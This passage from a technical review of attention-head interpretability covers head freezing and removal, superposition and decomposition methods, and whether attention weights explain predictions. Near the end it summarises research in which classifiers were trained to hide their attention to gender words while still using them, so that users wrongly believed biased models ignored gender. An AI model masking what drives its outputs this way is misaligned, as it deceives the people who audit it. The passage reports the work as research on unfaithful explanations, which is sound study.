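| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

The average relative loss in this table is about 9% for freezing and 26% for removal. Freezing avoids almost all the damage that removal does for named entities, but only a quarter of it on MNLI, where the model has to compare two sentences. This fits Kovaleva and colleagues' finding that two useful BERT heads matched words between sentences, since the positions of matching words change with every pair.

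The 8% average also includes a much larger drop on grammar, where the CoLA score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a relative loss of 34%. Hassid and colleagues write that no drop exceeded 20%, but they may have meant percentage points or averages over tasks.

The probing set-up makes constant attention look better than it might in normal use. The classifier is trained on the altered vectors, so it can adapt to them. It also takes input from every layer, and the last column shows how well it performs with no attention at all. Part-of-speech labelling, for instance, depends mostly on the word itself.

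Performance fell much more on predicting hidden words, the task on which BERT and RoBERTa were originally trained. Log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5 in the base models, which multiplies perplexity by roughly 3 to 4.5 if the logarithm is natural. It rose by only 0.44 in ELECTRA, a similar encoder trained on a different task. Hassid and colleagues infer that models adapt less easily on the task they were trained for. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting hidden words to begin with, so it had less performance to lose. Choosing an exact word may also require more information about the text than choosing a label does.

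### Current language models and retrieval from context

All these models are encoders or translation systems from 2020 or earlier. In newer experiments on models that generate text from left to right, fixed attention is also enough for some tasks, but performance drops severely when the model has to retrieve something from its context.

Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025), in *Deconstructing Attention*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters. In one version, the queries and keys always came from the same stored passage, so every text got the same attention weights. With these fixed weights in every layer, average accuracy on seven language-understanding tasks was 50.0%, compared with 51.9% for ordinary attention and 39.9% for guessing. But accuracy on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, fell from 22.9% to 1.4%. With ordinary attention in every second layer,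 LAMBADA accuracy was 20.3%. The gap on the seven tasks is small partly because the ordinary model was weak and had little accuracy to lose.

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained models whose attention layers mixed positions using fixed random matrices. These models matched ordinary transformers at adding ten-digit numbers and classifying reviews. But when asked for the value paired with a given key in a list of up to 30 pairs, they were right 11% of the time, while the ordinary transformer was always right.

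In another experiment, Dong and colleagues froze only the query and key matrices, at their random starting values. The attention weights could still vary with the text, and retrieval accuracy was 97%. Retrieval therefore depended on weights that respond to the input, but hardly on whether the query and key matrices were trained.

Freezing a minority of heads is much less harmful. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, looked for heads whose weights vary little between texts and replaced each head's weights with an approximation of their average pattern. In a 144-head model with 124 million parameters, they froze 36 heads halfway through training. Perplexity immediately rose by about 5%, but by the end of training it was only 0.77% higher than the ordinary model's, averaged over three runs. Freezing the same share of heads after training raised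 perplexity by 8.2%. Most of the apparent redundancy therefore came from the rest of the model adapting to the frozen heads.

In a matched comparison, removing the 36 heads raised perplexity by 0.81%, only slightly more than the 0.66% from freezing them. When Li and colleagues later used Michel and colleagues' importance score to choose which heads to remove, removal did better than freezing. A head whose weights vary little is easy to freeze, but it isn't necessarily the best one to remove.

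The frozen heads were mostly in the early layers, and they were broad. Their normalised entropy averaged 0.84, compared with 0.68 for other heads in the same layers. This partly follows from how the method measures variance. If a head spreads its weight equally over $k$ unpredictable positions out of $n$, the expected squared distance between a row of weights and the average row is

$$\frac{1}{k}-\frac{1}{n}$$

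With 40 positions, this is 0.975 for a head that attends to one word and 0.225 for a head that attends to four. The method would therefore freeze a scattered head with peaked rows among the last, so we can learn little about such heads from the small losses.

These partly frozen models did not get worse at retrieval. Li and colleagues trained several models to recall eight key–value pairs and then tested them on 64. A model with a quarter of its heads frozen late in pretraining scored 54%, compared with 26% for the ordinary model and 27% to 29% for models with heads removed. The advantage was much smaller when they froze the heads earlier, and it did not appear consistently when they froze heads in a model already trained on the task. It is therefore safer to conclude that the remaining heads were enough for retrieval than that freezing heads improves it.

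Qwen3-4B, the largest model in the study, had no further training to adapt it to the frozen heads. Its average accuracy on five tasks fell by 0.4 percentage points with 10% of heads frozen, 1.8 with 20% and 4.8 with 30%. None of these tasks tests retrieval from a long text. To test that, *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) proposes setting the query and key matrices of one layer at a time to zero, which makes that layer's attention uniform, and measuring how much recall the model loses. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) found low retrieval accuracy after flattening the attention weights in RecurrentGemma-2B, but cautions that its flattening method may have been inadequate.

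Making attention uniform can also improve a model. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) made attention uniform in small models that judge whether brackets match. On unfamiliar sequences, this hurt models with heads that detect violations of the matching rule, but helped some models whose heads had another recognisable pattern. An attention pattern that people can describe may therefore make a model less accurate.

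Software that reuses attention weights offers weaker evidence. *AttnCache* (2025) reports that sentences with different meanings can have very similar attention maps, and saves computation by looking up a similar stored map. *Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) transfers maps from one model to another and finds that they fit badly in the earliest layers. In both cases the map still depends on the current text, so success doesn't show that one fixed pattern would work.

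### Three outcomes of removal and freezing

Together, the two tests sort heads, or groups of heads, by what the model needs from them:

| Outcome | What it suggests | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Survives removal and freezing | The model doesn't need the output for this test, or can get the information elsewhere | The 36 low-variance heads, after further training: perplexity up 0.66% when frozen and 0.81% when removed |
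| Survives freezing only | The model needs an average of value vectors, but the weights needn't depend on the text | Self-attention in English–Romanian translation: 33.0 BLEU when learned, 32.9 when fixed, 27.0 when removed |
| Survives neither | The model needs weights that depend on the text | Attention in all layers on LAMBADA: 22.9% when learned, 1.4% when fixed, 0% when removed |

A model could also perform well with a head removed but poorly with that head's attention fixed, because a badly chosen pattern can do more harm than removing the head. In RoBERTa-large, for example, making every token attend only to itself gave a score of 0.72 on MRPC, while removing all the heads gave 0.80.

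The examples in the table all involve groups of heads. As with removal, the effects of freezing single heads don't add up to the effect of freezing them together. When Li and colleagues froze low-variance heads one at a time, perplexity rose by an average of 0.058%. For 36 heads that would add up to about 2%, but freezing all 36 together raised perplexity by 5%.

For a scattered head, the most informative test would compare freezing it at its average attention pattern with removing it, without retraining the model in either case. If only removal hurt the model's performance, the head would be supplying a useful average, and the model could do without the variation that appears as irregular cells in the head's heatmap. If freezing hurt performance as much as removal, the model would depend on where the head attends in each text, and it would be worth searching for the rule that determines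 this.

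## How a scattered head may mix several functions or share one with other heads

A scattered head may carry out several functions, or share one with other heads. A head that does one job on names and another on numbers would have an irregular heatmap even if both jobs were simple, and a job that several heads share might not be recognisable in any of them. In either case, the individual head would be the wrong unit to inspect when looking for a rule. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this hypothesis attention superposition in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. They and others have tried to test it by splitting heads into smaller parts.

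### Two rules in one head

Suppose an invented head has learned that pronouns attend to names and that units of money attend to numbers. Its score from position $i$ to position $j$ is the sum of two terms:

$$s_{ij}=4\,(x_i\cdot a_1)(b_1\cdot x_j)+4\,(x_i\cdot a_2)(b_2\cdot x_j)$$

Here $a_1$ and $b_1$ are the directions for "pronoun" and "name", and $a_2$ and $b_2$ are those for "unit of money" and "number". In the text "Ana owed 40 euros, she said", the score is 4 from "she" to "Ana" and from "euros" to "40", and 0 everywhere else. If each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, "she" gives 92% of its weight to "Ana" and "euros" gives 95% to "40". The other rows are uniform. The heatmap has two bright cells with no evident relation, so an observer looking for a single rule would not find one.

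If a head's keys have 64 entries, it has room for 64 such rules with perpendicular directions. If it learns more, some directions have to overlap and the rules interfere. Suppose the direction for "40" has a cosine of 0.3 with the one for names. Then "she" has a score of 1.2 for "40", and the weight on "40" rises from 1.7% to 5.4%, which helps neither rule.

A rule can also be hard to spot when heads share it. Suppose two heads each put 0.3 of the attention from "she" on "Ana" and pass on the same feature, and a later neuron responds when the total exceeds 0.5. Neither head can trigger the neuron alone, whereas either of two backup heads could, and the cell for "she" and "Ana" is only moderately bright in each heatmap. He et al. cite a constructed example in which two heads carried out five known rules.

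Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, prefer to reserve the term "superposition" for layers that perform more computations than they have heads. Evidence that several heads share a function therefore doesn't establish superposition in this stricter sense.

### Sparse autoencoders on head outputs

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for multiple jobs in all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. At each position, they joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into one vector $z$ of 768 numbers. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, or features, and rebuilds each vector from a few of them:

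$$z\approx b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is its strength (usually zero) and $b$ is a constant. On average, 3 to 21 features were active at a position, depending on the layer. People could interpret about 80% of the features in a sample of only 30 per layer, and the share varied from 60% to 97%.

Each feature's direction has a slice of 64 entries for each head, and the lengths of these slices show which heads produce the feature. If three heads have slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 and the rest are zero, the first head's share is 0.9 out of 1.5, or 60%. For each head, Kissane and colleagues inspected the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, which suggests that about 90% of the heads do at least two different tasks. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed a broader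 rule connecting some of the features.

They confirmed the result for one head without the autoencoder. The features of head 10.2 (head 2 of layer 10, counting from zero) suggested that it copied digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also predicted the characters that follow "pic.twitter.com/". On artificial texts for each task, removing this head changed the loss more than removing any other head in the layer. An ablation study could easily have missed the distinction between these two functions. As Kadem and Zheng point out, removing a head with several functions disrupts all of them at once, so the test shows that the head matters but doesn't identify its functions.

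A head's rule may also have a condition that a heatmap doesn't show. Induction heads attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, and Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.1 mostly needs at least two matching tokens in a row. They took real examples with a longer match and replaced one of the matching tokens so that only one still matched. Head 5.1's average weight on the expected target fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still gave it 0.43. On texts where only single words repeat, head 5.1 would not look like an induction head.

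Kissane and colleagues did not compare scattered heads with others. If about 90% of heads have several functions, then many heads with regular heatmaps must too, so mixing functions can't be enough to make a head look scattered. A head's heatmap may also depend on how often each function applies. A head that nearly always attends to the previous token would still show a diagonal even if it had ten other functions that rarely applied.

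### Low-rank sparse attention

An autoencoder describes what heads pass on, but it doesn't explain where they attend. He and colleagues therefore replaced whole attention layers with a larger set of simpler units, a method they call low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. Each unit computes attention weights from queries and keys as an ordinary head does, but it takes only one number $v_j^h$ from each token and writes in only one direction $w_h$. The activation of unit $h$ at position $i$ and the output of the whole layer are

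$$z_i^h=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h,\qquad \hat o_i=\sum_{h\,\in\,\text{top }K} z_i^h\,w_h$$

Only the $K$ units with the largest activations contribute at each position. Training on 800 million tokens of text minimises the squared difference between $\hat o_i$ and the original layer's output.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
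| Separate sets of query and key matrices | 96 | 256 |
| Units active at each position | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

In Pythia, 64 units share each set of query and key matrices. These units have identical attention weights and differ only in what they take from the tokens and where they write it. He and colleagues therefore interpret a unit by looking at its contributions, $\alpha_{ij}^h v_j^h$. A shared attention map could look scattered even if each unit's contributions came from a recognisable group of tokens.

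Many units had narrow functions. In Pythia, one unit predicted "you" by induction, and two of the original heads contributed almost equally to it. Other units found the words behind an abbreviation or predicted the next number in a series. In Llama, some units attended from all later tokens to words on one topic, such as the presidency, alcohol addiction or medication instructions. A head that combined several such units would have bright columns at different words in each text, much like a scattered head.

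When Llama read "36+62=", three units collected information about the first number. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to those ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to those ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. A heatmap would show only the weight from "=" to "36" in a single cell, without distinguishing the three units.

To score interpretability, He and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, eight texts that strongly activated a unit and asked for a short explanation. GPT-4o then used the explanation to predict the unit's activations in four strongly activating texts and four random ones. They repeated this for the contributions of earlier tokens, using 100 units per layer, and compared the scores with those of sparse autoencoder features. Lorsa units scored higher in 6 of the 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and did not differ significantly in the other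 15. Splitting attention this way therefore produced units about as easy to explain as autoencoder features, which had no attention pattern to account for.

He and colleagues also used the method to estimate how often heads share a function. For each unit in Pythia, they counted the original heads needed to account for 90% of it. About half the units came mainly from one head, a quarter from two, an eighth from three and the remaining eighth from more. Their main text gives a different figure, with about 25% of units spread over several heads. Sharing seems common on either figure, but many functions belong mainly to one head.

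### Splitting the attention scores

A more direct approach splits the scores that the original model computes. In *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (Franco and Crovella, 2024), each head of GPT-2 small has its query and key matrices combined into one matrix, which a singular value decomposition divides into 64 slices:

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{k=1}^{64}\sigma_k\,(x_i\cdot u_k)(v_k\cdot x_j)$$

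Like a rule in the invented head, each slice adds to the score when position $i$ has one feature and position $j$ has another. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of slices whose contributions summed to zero or less, treating it as noise. Usually 20 or fewer slices remained, and often only two or three.

The slices matched the known functions of some heads. A previous-token head mainly used one slice, while a head that finds duplicate words used many, as it would have to if it compares the words in full. The researchers also removed or strengthened the parts of earlier heads' outputs that the selected slices read. On a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name, removing these parts usually made performance worse and strengthening them improved it, although the vectors typically changed by less than 1% in length.

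The small number of slices is weaker evidence than the interventions, because the selection rule would also produce a small set from random numbers. If 64 random contributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 summed to 8, a typical positive total, removing the five or so largest would bring the sum to zero.

The slices also may not match the rules that the head learned. The two rules in the invented head are equally strong, so the decomposition is not unique. In one valid decomposition, the first slice reads "pronoun or unit of money" and "name or number", and the second reads "pronoun minus unit of money" and "name minus number". Each slice adds 2 to the score from "she" to "Ana". From "she" to "40", the first adds 2 and the second subtracts 2. The totals, 4 and 0, are correct even though neither slice is one of the rules.

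Franco and Crovella analysed only cases in which a head gave more than half its weight to one token other than the first. Their method could therefore suit scattered heads with peaked rows. If the bright cells of such a head fell into a few groups that used different slices, each group might have its own rule. The method hasn't been tried on broad heads.

Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple parts of the same kind, without requiring them to be perpendicular. They trained the split so that only a few parts matter for any given token. Switching off any combination of the others, even one chosen to do the most damage, should not change the model's output.

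One pair of these parts, one in the query matrix and one in the key matrix, produced attention to recent tokens in most heads of the second layer. Switching off the query part greatly reduced this attention in all the heads that had it. The head that attended most to the previous token gave it only about 60% of its attention. With the same query part and a different key part, this head also attended to punctuation, line breaks and some common words. So the head mixed two functions and shared both with other heads.

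The heads that attended to recent tokens took mostly different information from them. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that sharing a function may let a layer move more information than one head could carry. If so, heads with similar attention patterns aren't necessarily redundant.

### Inferring functions from parameters

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) sets attention maps aside entirely. Its method, MAPS, asks which words a head would make more likely if it attended to a given word. It multiplies the head's value and output matrices $W_{VO}$ by the model's table of input vectors $E$ and by the matrix $U$ that turns final vectors into word scores:

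$$M=E\,W_{VO}\,U$$

The row of $M$ for "France" contains a score for every token in the vocabulary. If "Paris" has one of the highest scores, and the same holds for other countries and their capitals, the head probably maps countries to capitals. Elhelo and Geva tested 20 such relations in six models and assigned a relation to a head if it held for at least 15% of that relation's word pairs.

Removing the heads assigned to a relation confirmed that they mattered for it. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for capitals reduced accuracy on capitals from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Performance on other tasks did not suffer. Predictions made from a head's parameters also correlated well with what the head did on real prompts, but the correlation was weaker for some relations when the head could attend to the whole prompt. For the relation between a word and its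 last letter in Llama-3.1-8B, it fell from 0.67 to 0.36, so a head's parameters do not always predict what it does in context.

Without specifying a relation in advance, Elhelo and Geva chose the 30 tokens that each head's matrices amplified most and listed the five highest-scoring outputs for each token. They then asked GPT-4o to describe any pattern or say there was none. It described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, with a range of 60% to 96% in the middle and upper layers and 20% to 60% in the early and last layers. The patterns included lengthening a time period (from day to month, for example), capitalising a word and completing a word fragment.

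These descriptions can be wrong. In a human check, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time about whether there was a pattern. It reliably noticed patterns that people could see, so most of its errors were presumably false alarms. If all of them were, about 42% of heads would have a real pattern instead of 62%.

MAPS can suggest a function for a head with a scattered heatmap because it doesn't use the heatmap. For the same reason, it can't explain where the head attends. It also can't describe an operation that doesn't convert one token into another, such as measuring the proportion of German words. Its coverage is poor in the early layers, where many of the broad heads in BERT and GPT-2 small are. A head without a described pattern may therefore have a function that can't be expressed as a mapping between tokens.

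The results also complicate the claim in Kadem and Zheng's review that larger models put more functions into each head. Elhelo and Geva sorted their relations into four categories, including knowledge and translation. Among heads with at least one relation, 38% in GPT-2 XL covered more than one category, compared with 20% in Pythia 12B and 11% in Llama-3.1-70B. The figure was also 11% in the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, so Llama's low figures may come from its design, in which groups of heads share keys and values. The 20 relations also cover only a small part of what a large model can do.

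### Lost information and imposed structure

Every method that rebuilds a layer's output loses some of it. In tests on Pythia-160M, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance unexplained. Kissane and colleagues report that their autoencoders for GPT-2 small preserved 76% to 99% of each layer's benefit to the model's predictions. They measured that benefit against zero ablation, which can exaggerate it and make the percentages too high. The missing part could include the functions that are hardest to describe, and a scattered head might contribute a lot to it.

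A more basic problem is that these methods are designed to find sparse parts and will return them whether or not the model uses them. Lorsa also learns its own attention weights. When He and colleagues kept the model's original query and key matrices instead, unexplained variance rose only from 11.3% to 12.4%. They take the difference as evidence that the units learn something extra, but it also means the units can reproduce the layer slightly better with attention patterns the model never computed.

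The number of parts found can also depend on the training settings. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, trained autoencoders with a million features on Llama-3.1-8B's attention outputs, and 87% of the features never became active. The outputs effectively occupy only about 60% of the available dimensions, so many randomly chosen starting directions were of little use. Better starting directions and a different optimiser reduced the inactive share to below 1%, so the same model appeared to have more than seven times as many attention features. Wang and colleagues note that the success of such methods doesn't directly test the superposition hypothesis.

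Bushnaq and colleagues checked their method for this problem. When they varied the number of available parts eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. When they applied transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders, to the feed-forward networks, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size. A stable count is a good sign, but their split was not fully robust. The KL divergence between its outputs and the original model's was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination and 25 after 160 steps.

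The evidence is strongest where researchers tested a proposed function without using the decomposition that suggested it, as Kissane and colleagues did for head 10.2. Such tests on individual heads make it clear that mixing occurs, but they don't establish how much of the irregular attention in a typical model it explains.

### Models trained for sparse attention

Another approach is to change the model until its attention is easier to read. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, fine-tuned trained language models to use as few links between tokens as possible. They multiplied each attention weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1, with a probability of being open that depends on the query and key. Training then solves

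$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l|\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad L\le\tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer $l$, $L$ is the prediction loss and $\tau$ is the highest loss allowed. The pressure to close gates increases while the loss is below the limit and decreases when it is above.

| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
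| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss allowed after fine-tuning | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Length of training texts | 64 tokens | 512 tokens |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

The increases in loss correspond to about 2% and 4% higher perplexity. In a preliminary test on longer texts, a sparse version of a one-billion-parameter Llama model found a hidden fact 91.9% of the time, versus 91.8% with ordinary attention. Performance therefore suffered little on these measures, and the main drawback was the training required.

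Most of the scattered weight disappears. If the percentage for GPT-2 counts only pairs the model allows, a head has on average about five open links in a 64-token text. In an example from Draye and colleagues, several heads were almost inactive and others kept diagonal patterns. Attention to the first token also fell to nearly zero from the sixth layer on. A closed gate removes weight without giving it to another token, so a head with nothing to contribute no longer needs an attention sink.

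*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey, says that this kind of training makes attention patterns interpretable, but the direct evidence is narrower. Draye and colleagues showed that fewer parts were needed to explain particular tasks. For one prompt that required copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads accounted for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 heads in the original. The 9 heads also had cleaner induction patterns. However, Draye and colleagues did not count scattered heads before and after training, and a head with only five links can still have no visible rule for where those links fall.

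Draye and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reorganises the computation rather than just removing useless links. On two tasks, only 40% to 50% of the most important heads were the same in the sparse model and the original. For individual links within a head, the overlap was 5% to 10%, compared with 2% to 5% for randomly matched heads. GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without most of its scattered attention, but we can learn little from the remaining links about what the original ones did.

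## Whether attention weights explain a model's output

People often highlight the words that received the most attention and present them as the reason for a model's answer. Such an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose a model that screens job applications rejects someone because of their postcode, while most of its attention falls on "no relevant experience". The highlighted phrase looks like a reasonable ground for the rejection, but the model didn't reject the applicant for that reason. Serrano and Smith (2019) point out in *Is Attention Interpretable?* that an explanation can also be faithful when the answer is wrong, because faithfulness concerns what the model did and not whether it was right.

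Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) reports that attention weights closely resembled human judgements of where to look, but people can't see which words a model used. To test faithfulness, researchers change the text, the weights or the model, and check whether the output responds as expected from the weights. The dispute over such tests began in 2019 and concerned small classifiers, not transformers.

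### Attention and other measures of importance

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mainly studied classifiers with a recurrent encoder, which reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turns the average into a prediction. They reasoned that if the weights explained the prediction, words with more weight should also matter more by other measures.

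They used two such measures. A word's gradient measures how steeply the output responds to a small change in that word, with the attention weights held fixed. Leave-one-out importance is the change in the output when the word is deleted. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of words and 0 if they agree on half the pairs. For contrast, they tested an averaging encoder, which computes each vector from one word alone. The ranges in the table cover the different classes in a dataset.

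| Dataset | Attention vs. gradient, recurrent | Attention vs. gradient, averaging | Attention vs. leave-one-out, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| Inference between two sentences | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

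A τ of 0.4 means that attention and gradients put 70% of the word pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Jain and Wallace suspect that agreement was weak because the recurrent encoder mixes words before they reach the attention layer, the same problem Mareček and Rosa warned about in the higher layers of a transformer. The much better results for the averaging encoder support this suspicion.

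Jain and Wallace don't treat gradients as the truth about importance, and they acknowledge that a long text contains many irrelevant words whose ranking is mostly noise. But that noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which generally agreed with each other better than attention agreed with either.

### Different weights with the same prediction

Jain and Wallace also asked whether other weights would have changed the prediction. First they shuffled each text's weights at random 100 times. Then they searched for weights $\tilde\alpha$ as different as possible from the original weights $\hat\alpha$ that left the prediction $\hat y$ almost unchanged. In simplified form, the search solves

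$$\max_{\tilde\alpha}\ \mathrm{JSD}(\tilde\alpha,\hat\alpha)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat y(\tilde\alpha),\hat y(\hat\alpha)\big)\le\epsilon$$

JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how different two sets of attention weights are and can't exceed 0.69. TVD, the total variation distance, measures the change in the predicted probabilities. The limit on TVD, $\epsilon$, was 0.01 for classification and 0.05 for question answering.

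In one negative film review, the original attention emphasised "waste". The search found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the predicted probability of a positive review stayed at 0.01. Shuffling the weights in this review changed the output by a median of only 0.006. The search often found weights whose JSD from the original weights was close to the maximum, even in some cases where one word had most of the original weight. Hospital records of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them are near-certain signs of the disease. Moving attention away from those words changed the prediction.

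The criterion is lenient when a model is confident. If the predicted probability is 0.01, any value from 0 to 0.02 passes, so the alternative weights may double the probability of a positive verdict or shrink it by any factor. The vector at "was" may also already encode that "waste" appears later in the review. In that case the classifier still uses "waste" under the new weights, and the experiment shows that the heatmap's labels are misleading, not that attention is irrelevant.

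### Removing weights and counting changed decisions

Serrano and Smith tested a weaker claim, that attention weights rank the vectors entering the attention layer by importance. They ignored whatever the encoder had mixed into those vectors. Their classifiers sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings. In the main design, the final attention layer averages sentence vectors rather than word vectors.

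For each text, they set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the others to sum to 1 and checked whether the predicted class changed. They did the same with a randomly chosen weight. Without rescaling, the weighted average would shrink towards zero, which never happens in training. Across the four datasets, about 8% to 12% of texts changed class when the largest weight was removed but not when the random one was. At most about 3% changed class only when the random weight was removed. Attention was thus a better guide than chance, but in 84% to 90% of texts neither removal changed the predicted class.

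Redundancy explains part of this. If three sentences in a question are clearly about sport, the classifier can lose any one of them and still choose the right topic. Serrano and Smith still found the result surprising, since these models typically attend to ten sentences or fewer.

Serrano and Smith removed attention weights cumulatively, starting from the top of a ranking, until the model's decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention often did better than a random order but clearly worse than ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the test texts. Serrano and Smith conclude that attention is a noisy predictor of importance. Their comparison has no perfect standard, because finding the smallest set of weights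 whose removal changes the decision would mean trying every combination.

### Rival models and hidden attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). The search for alternative weights had treated each weight as a free number, detached from the parameters that compute it. A trained model has to produce the weights for every text with the same parameters, so it may be unable to produce the alternatives at all. A fairer test, they argued, is to train a complete rival model. For each text, the rival's loss is

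$$\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where $a$ is the rival and $b$ the original. The first term rewards similar predictions and the second rewards different attention weights, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between the two.

They also gave every word equal weight and found that accuracy hardly fell on some datasets. A classifier that doesn't need learned attention for its task is a poor test of whether learned attention explains anything. Finally, they objected that an explanation need not be the only one. If two sentences each justify a verdict, highlighting either could be legitimate. This defence works for redundant evidence, but it is hard to extend to "was" in the film review.

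Wiegreffe and Pinter tested trained rival models only on classification. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried to extend the method to question answering and to inference between two sentences, but could not get the rivals to attend differently. Jain and Wallace had found alternative weights for individual texts in all their datasets, including ones for these kinds of tasks, so a model can't always learn the alternative weights that exist for individual texts. The failure also fits the observation in *Attention, please!* that attention weights mattered more for explaining tasks with two texts, where a model has to find the words in one text that are relevant to the other. But one failed attempt at training doesn't prove that no such rival exists.

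Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to hide their attention to chosen words. They added a penalty to the loss,

$$R=-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

where $I$ is the set of words to hide. The penalty is $0.69\lambda$ if those words get half the attention and $0.01\lambda$ if they get 1%. In one task, the classifier had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data that Pruthi and colleagues had adjusted so that gender was a useful clue. In another, it had to identify a person's gender in biographies labelled by their pronouns. The third was to judge a film review followed by an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, with the whole review as the part to hide.

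| Task | Encoder | Accuracy without the words | Normal training: accuracy (weight on the words) | Trained to hide: accuracy (weight on the words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | None | 93.8% | 96.3% (51.4%) | 96.2% (1.3%) |
| Occupation | Recurrent | 93.3% | 96.4% (50.3%) | 96.4% (0.08%) |
| Gender | None | 66.8% | 100% (99.2%) | 99.2% (0.8%) |
| Gender | Recurrent | 63.3% | 100% (96.8%) | 100% (almost 0%) |
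| Sentiment | None | 48.9% | 70.7% (48.4%) | 48.4% (8.7%) |
| Sentiment | Recurrent | 49.1% | 76.9% (77.7%) | 60.6% (0.04%) |

The gender task is the clearest case. Without pronouns, the classifiers were right about two thirds of the time. After being trained to put little attention on the pronouns, they gave them less than 1% of the attention but were right almost every time, so they must still have used them. The same training failed on the sentiment task for the model without an encoder, whose accuracy fell to chance.

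Pruthi and colleagues identified two ways the models kept using the hidden words. A recurrent encoder can copy information from a pronoun to its neighbours, which then receive the attention. Where the encoder can't do this, the vectors of the hidden words tend to grow longer. In the occupation task, a vector would have to be about 40 times as long to contribute as much at a weight of 1.3% as it did at 51.4%. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the same gap between weight and contribution in BERT.

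The experiment shows that a low attention weight doesn't prove that a model ignored a word, and that a developer could exploit this. It doesn't show that attention weights normally obscure what a model uses, because ordinary training doesn't include the penalty. In a user study, the manipulated weights led people to believe that biased classifiers did not rely on gender. Checking each head separately would not fully prevent such deception, because Pruthi and colleagues also describe a penalty on whichever head gives the hidden words the most weight.

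In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Bastings and Filippova questioned why researchers wanted to use attention as an explanation. People who ask for an explanation usually want to know which parts of the input led to the prediction, and saliency methods address this directly. They score each word by its gradient, by the effect of removing it, or by passing credit backwards through the network. These methods all account for the whole path from input to output, whereas an attention weight describes one step in it. But Madsen, Ismail and colleagues note in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) that saliency methods often measure sensitivity to tiny changes, which may differ from the effect of a change that a person would care about.

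### From one attention layer to many heads

These results don't carry over directly to transformers. The recurrent classifiers have one attention layer just before the output, so the whole prediction passes through a single set of weights that can be tested. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, each producing a new row of weights for every generated token, and no row is the obvious explanation. The answer also depends on other parts of the model, and changing a weight in one layer alters attention in later ones, a complication absent from Jain and Wallace's search.

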